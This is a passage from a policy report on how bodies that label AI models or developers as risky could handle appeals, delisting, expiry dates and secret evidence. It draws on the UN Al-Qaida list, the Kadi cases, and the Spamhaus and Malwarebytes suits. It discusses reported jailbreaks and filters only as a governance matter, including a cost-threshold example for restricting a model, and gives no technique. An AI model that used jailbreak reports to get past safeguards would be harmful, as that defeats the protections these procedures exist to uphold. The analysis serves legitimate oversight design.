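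Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside body could not judge compliance without a text that defines a military decision and the part a human must play in it.

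Researchers from both countries are working on this kind of problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check, and how the two countries might develop verification methods together. It cautions that the methods differ in maturity and still need testing.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be on 27 November, but no account of its results had appeared by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, a dispute over chips or rare earths could interrupt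 it even if neither side had a complaint about AI safety.

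## Disputed classifications, appeals and removal from the list

Even a careful classifier will sometimes label the wrong party, and a label that was right at first can go out of date. To contest a label, a developer or government needs prompt notice of it and reasons specific enough to answer, such as "sold access to this company on 3 May" rather than "links to hostile actors". It also needs the evidence, or at least a summary, because it cannot dispute evidence it knows nothing about. Someone who did not make the original decision should review the appeal by a set deadline, since a company can go bankrupt before it wins. Parties that did nothing wrong, and those that have since changed, also need a way off the list.

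Anthropic lacked many of these protections in 2026. The Commerce Department gave no specific reasons in its letter, and the official who labelled the company a supply-chain risk also heard its first appeal. People on the UN's list of Al-Qaida supporters once had even fewer protections. The Security Council added more gradually, partly under pressure from European judges.

### The Al-Qaida list and the Kadi judgments

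The list grew out of sanctions that the Security Council imposed on the Taliban in 1999. A committee of the Council's 15 members runs it. A state proposes a name, and the committee adds it if no member objects. Every country must then freeze the person's money, refuse them entry and keep weapons from them. The proposing state can keep its intelligence secret, even from most of the committee. In the early years, listed people had no hearing and often received no reasons, and any committee member could block their removal.

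Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets to comply. He sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that merely carried out the Security Council's orders. The European Court of Justice overturned that judgment in 2008. According to its press summary, EU courts must give such measures "in principle the full review" to check that they respect fundamental rights.

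The judges accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's money without warning, because he might otherwise have moved it. But the EU had to give him its reasons when it froze the money or soon afterwards, and it had never done so. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The European Commission obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, invited Kadi's comments and kept him on the EU list. In July 2013 the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission again. The court held that if a listed person disputes the reasons, the authority must prove at least one of them with solid facts. The authority cannot withhold evidence from the judges by calling it secret. The judges decide whether the secrecy is justified, and if it is, they can let the person see a summary, and they can give less weight to anything the person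 had no chance to answer. Most of the accusations against Kadi were detailed enough to answer, but the EU had no evidence for them because the UN committee had passed on only its summary.

Neither judgment could remove Kadi from the UN list, since an EU court has no authority over the Security Council. But European governments could no longer obey the Council without risking a breach of EU law, which gave them a strong reason to seek a fairer procedure. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) concludes from the negotiations that a court was never a realistic option. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson instead.

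### How the Ombudsperson reviews a listing

The UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson, an independent reviewer. The table traces the case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman who was removed from the list in 2025.

| Step | What happens | Date in Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | The listed person writes to the Ombudsperson, who accepts the case and sends it to the committee | 28 December 2023 |
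| Information gathering | The Ombudsperson asks the relevant states for facts and documents, for four months and up to two more | Ended 28 June 2024 |
| Dialogue | The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, usually in person, and writes a report with a recommendation, within two months and up to two more | Report sent 28 October 2024 |
| Presentation | The Ombudsperson presents the report to the committee and answers questions | 23 December 2024 |
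| Decision | The committee has 60 days to act on a recommendation to delist | Removed 21 February 2025 |
| Explanation | The petitioner receives the report, without the parts that raise security concerns | 19 March 2025 |

Petitioners need no lawyer and can write in any format, according to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*. The test is whether the listing now has a "reasonable and credible basis". This standard is well below criminal proof because sanctions are meant to prevent attacks. Ideally, they apply before anyone commits a crime, as a former Ombudsperson explained in a speech published by the United Nations (2016).

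At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and any committee member could block a removal. The Council reversed this rule in 2011, and if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name now comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it. A member that cannot persuade the other 14 can ask to send the case to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The sanctions stay in force in the meantime. By spring 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation, according to the United Nations.

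Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in 2022. Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente du Conseil*, counted 112 accepted petitions since the office opened. Of these, 105 had completed the process, with 72 granted and 33 denied. The granted petitions took 67 people and 28 organisations off the UN list, including Kadi, who came off it in October 2012, nine months before he won his last case in Europe.

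The 69% success rate shows that many listings failed to meet even a low standard of proof when reviewed afresh. It does not show that 69% of the listings were mistakes, because people with good cases are more likely to petition, and some had cut their ties to Al-Qaida years after a correct listing. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*, stresses that the review covers only what states and the petitioner provide during the process and does not judge the original decision.

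### Limits of the Ombudsperson's office

Dumont was removed from the list almost 14 months after his case began. During the last 60 days, the committee could have united against the recommendation to remove him. In the three most recent refusals, the committee decided on the day of the presentation. A petitioner whom the Ombudsperson recommends removing therefore stays under sanctions about two months longer than the committee takes to refuse a petition.

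Since June 2024, petitioners have received almost all of the Ombudsperson's report, but only after the decision, so they can use it in a second petition but not to correct a mistake in the first. Before the decision, they depend on the Ombudsperson's questions to learn the case against them. The Ombudsperson depends on governments for information. The office has 22 agreements or standing arrangements for seeing classified information, but states can still decline to share it. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven states did not reply.

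The Ombudsperson's position is also less secure than a judge's. Malanjum worked as a consultant, and his contract depended on the UN approving its budget. During the UN's cash shortage he had to cancel a trip to interview a petitioner, which delayed the case by two months. He resigned in March 2025, with effect from October. In a speech published by the United Nations (2023), the Ombudsperson had already warned that the office could lose its recognition by the EU's court if problems of this kind were not resolved. Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, examined the office in a 2012 United Nations report and wanted the reviewer's decisions to be final.

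A political decision can also remove a name faster than a petition. In November 2025 the Security Council removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister from the sanctions list, according to *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. Delegates mostly talked about Syria's economic recovery. People on the UN's other sanctions lists cannot use the Ombudsperson and must apply through a separate office, according to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*.

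The 2011 voting rule would have a stronger effect in a two-member body, such as the American and Chinese council that Scher and colleagues propose. If a reviewer recommended clearing a Chinese laboratory, the label would lapse unless both countries voted to keep it, and China would not vote to keep it. If the reviewer recommended keeping the label and removal needed both votes, China could not remove it alone. The reviewer would in effect decide every case, so the two countries would have to choose the reviewer as carefully as they negotiated the treaty.

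### Spamhaus and the cost of a disputed listing

Private companies and nonprofits also run lists that can ruin a business, and those listed usually have to go to an ordinary court to challenge the listing. The Spamhaus Project, a British nonprofit, lists internet addresses that send unwanted bulk email, and internet providers use the list to block mail.

In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Chicago, sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with its present and future contracts. Spamhaus answered the suit but then withdrew, arguing that an American court had no power over it. The judge therefore accepted e360's claims by default, awarded the company $11,715,000 and ordered Spamhaus to stop listing it. According to Justia's *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9,250,000 of the award was for work that e360 said it might have won from prospective customers.

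Spamhaus then returned to the case, and in 2007 the appeals court upheld the default but threw out the order and the damages, which rested only on a sworn statement by e360's owner (FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007)). The lower court awarded $27,002 after a trial on damages. In 2011 the appeals court cut this to $3, a dollar for each claim. Writing for the court in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) explained that e360 had ignored its duty to disclose evidence and had counted its lost revenue without subtracting its costs.

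The result protects classifiers from inflated claims, because a listed company has to prove what the label cost it. But the courts spent five years on the case and never decided whether e360 sent spam. Leyden observed in *Court junks 11m judgment against Spamhaus* (2007) that Spamhaus could hardly argue the point because of the default. For almost a year an order also barred Spamhaus from listing e360, though no judge had examined the evidence. An international AI classifier sued in a foreign court would face the same choice about whether to appear. If it stayed away to protect its independence, it could lose without defending its finding. Its founders should therefore agree in advance where companies can sue it and whether a court can suspend a label before a hearing.

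### Malwarebytes and the limits of immunity

Malwarebytes sells software that finds and removes harmful programs. In October 2016 it changed its criteria and began to flag two products from a competitor, Enigma Software, as "potentially unwanted programs". On computers that had both companies' software, Malwarebytes blocked Enigma's products and warned customers about them. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had changed the criteria to hurt a rival.

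In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives makers of filtering tools broad immunity when they help users block material that the makers consider obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". The provision granting this immunity does not mention good faith, although the one just before it does. In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that the immunity does not cover a company that blocks a competitor's program for anticompetitive reasons. The dissenting judge argued that Congress had written a broad immunity and that courts should apply it as written.

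In 2023, the same court considered whether the labels were opinions or statements of fact that a court could find false. By two votes to one, it held that "malicious" and "threat" are statements of fact when a security company applies them to a competitor's software, but that "potentially unwanted program" is an opinion. The dissenting judge thought all the terms were opinions. Almost seven years into the dispute, the court let Enigma's main claims continue without deciding whether the labels were false.

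The 2023 ruling gives classifiers a reason to be vague, because a company that calls a rival's model "harmful" may have to defend the word in court. "Potentially concerning" is legally safer but tells users very little. A statute could correct this by protecting classifiers that publish their criteria, follow them and correct errors promptly, but it should not protect those that label a competitor for commercial gain. This matters for the industry's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, because companies could use it to rate each other's models. The FRONTIER Act's immunity for assessors covers lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it may not help an assessor sued by a developer over a false alarm.

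Under a test of good faith, every company on the list can allege a bad motive, and an honest classifier may have to hand over years of internal messages to disprove it. A classifier with no products to sell would be much harder to accuse of hurting a rival, which is another reason not to let developers do the labelling.

### Restricting first and proving later

None of these procedures is fast enough for an AI system that could cause serious harm within days. The Ombudsperson takes more than a year, and the courts can take longer. The classifier must therefore either restrict a model before it has proof or leave the model available while it investigates.

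Suppose testers report a jailbreak. If it is serious, attackers will need three days to use it and will then cause $2 billion in damage. Checking the report takes four days, and switching the model off costs its developer and users $20 million a day. A four-day shutdown costs $80 million, so it is worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 4% chance of being serious (80 divided by 2,000). If the shutdown lasts 18 days, as the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, it costs $360 million and the threshold rises to 18%.

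If the testers could check the report in one day, nobody would need to restrict the model before knowing the answer, because attackers would still need two more days. Paying for a team that can start work on a Friday night may therefore protect both sides better than a more elaborate appeal. Where no team can be that fast, the first restriction should require little evidence but last only a few days, and each extension should require more evidence. The 2008 Kadi judgment similarly allowed a freeze without warning but required reasons soon afterwards.

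Whether to give notice before restricting a model depends on the kind of label. A day's warning gives a developer with a careless but honest safety team time to fix the flaw, but a hostile group can use it to copy the model's weights to another country, which could make the restriction useless.

A wrongly restricted developer could also receive compensation. American courts usually require a party that wins a temporary order to put up money in case the order proves unjustified. The sponsors of an organization that classifies AI systems could keep a fund for the same purpose. This would make early restrictions fairer, but officials who had to draw on the fund might hesitate when they needed to act within hours. A cap on payments would make them less likely to hesitate.

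### Confidence levels and expiry dates

The investigators in Syria graded their evidence from insufficient to overwhelming. A body that classifies AI systems could likewise give separate estimates of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In an emergency, the first label will often be "unlikely but very severe", which a single word such as "harmful" cannot express.

Officials may read "low confidence" as permission to wait. An internet provider that blocks every address on a list has a similar problem, because its software can only block an address or allow it. The parties should therefore agree beforehand on the response to each combination of likelihood and severity, for example a three-day partial restriction for a 5% chance of a severe attack. The classifier should also revise its estimate daily during an emergency and publish the changes. If it lowers the estimate from 20%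 to 2% on the second day, the developer can ask for the restriction to end without having to prove that the original estimate was unreasonable.

A name stays on the Al-Qaida list until somebody removes it, so delay hurts the listed person. An expiry date would shift the burden of acting to the classifier. For example, a label could lapse after 90 days unless the classifier renewed it with current evidence. Expiry suits AI classifications because developers change their models and safeguards so often.

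Renewals take up staff time. A classifier with 40 active labels would have to consider about 160 renewals a year. If each took a team five working days, it would need between three and four teams, which might then be unavailable when a new danger appeared. A label can also expire in the middle of an investigation, allowing a dangerous model back on sale. One answer is to allow a single short extension, approved by somebody other than the investigators. Labels on hostile actors should last longer than labels on deployments, since a criminal group can wait 90 days for a label to expire.

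### Repairing a flaw instead of banning a model

When a label is based on a specific flaw, the developer's obvious way off the list is to fix it. The classifier sends the developer the prompts that caused the failure, sets a deadline and repeats the test with new prompts of the same kind. In the meantime, the developer might switch off only the affected ability. If that cost $2 million a day instead of the $20 million in the earlier example, a four-day restriction would be worthwhile at a probability as low as 0.4%.

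This would have suited the dispute over Fable 5, which ended after Anthropic added a filter against the technique. But a repair can be incomplete. A filter that stops 99% of attempts still lets through about ten in every thousand, and attackers can automate thousands of attempts. A filter can also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did. When harm could come within days, the classifier should lift the restriction only after a retest, even if the developer has promised a repair.

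A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A label can warn users, but a fix will reach only those who install it. The classifier would therefore have to finish most of its work on such models before their release.

### Secret evidence and cleared advocates

Some of the evidence behind a label will have to stay secret. A government may know from a spy that a criminal group is using a model, and the developer could identify the spy from the details. Britain has dealt with similar problems in deportation and terrorism cases since the late 1990s by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it on the accused person's behalf. They can talk freely with that person before seeing the evidence, but afterwards they normally need permission to discuss the case.

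A lawyer who cannot ask the client about the accusation may miss a simple innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court held, in a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, that the government must tell suspects enough about the allegations for them to give their advocates useful instructions. If the government refuses, it cannot rely on those allegations. An organization that classifies AI systems could adopt the same minimum. It might tell a developer that a group had used the developer's model to write code for attacks on hospitals, but not how the government knew.

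The advocate would also need an engineer with a security clearance. Suppose the secret file contains code that the group obtained from the model. A lawyer could ask whether weaker models would have produced the same code, but only an engineer could test this, and the result might change the finding.

Security clearances take months, so classifiers would need a standing group of cleared lawyers and engineers who could start within hours. Even then, an advocate who received a large file on Friday could not review it properly by Saturday. For a restriction of a few days, the advocate could check only whether the central piece of evidence was genuine and recent, and leave the full challenge until the restriction first came up for extension.

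Rival states are unlikely to give security clearance to each other's advocates. A reviewer from a third country, with access agreements like the Ombudsperson's, could read both sides' files and question the accused, but either government could withhold information from that reviewer. The 2013 Kadi judgment offers a useful rule here: an accusation fails if the accuser will not show the reviewer the evidence. Under this rule, a government with a true accusation and a vulnerable source may have to choose between losing the source and letting the label lapse.
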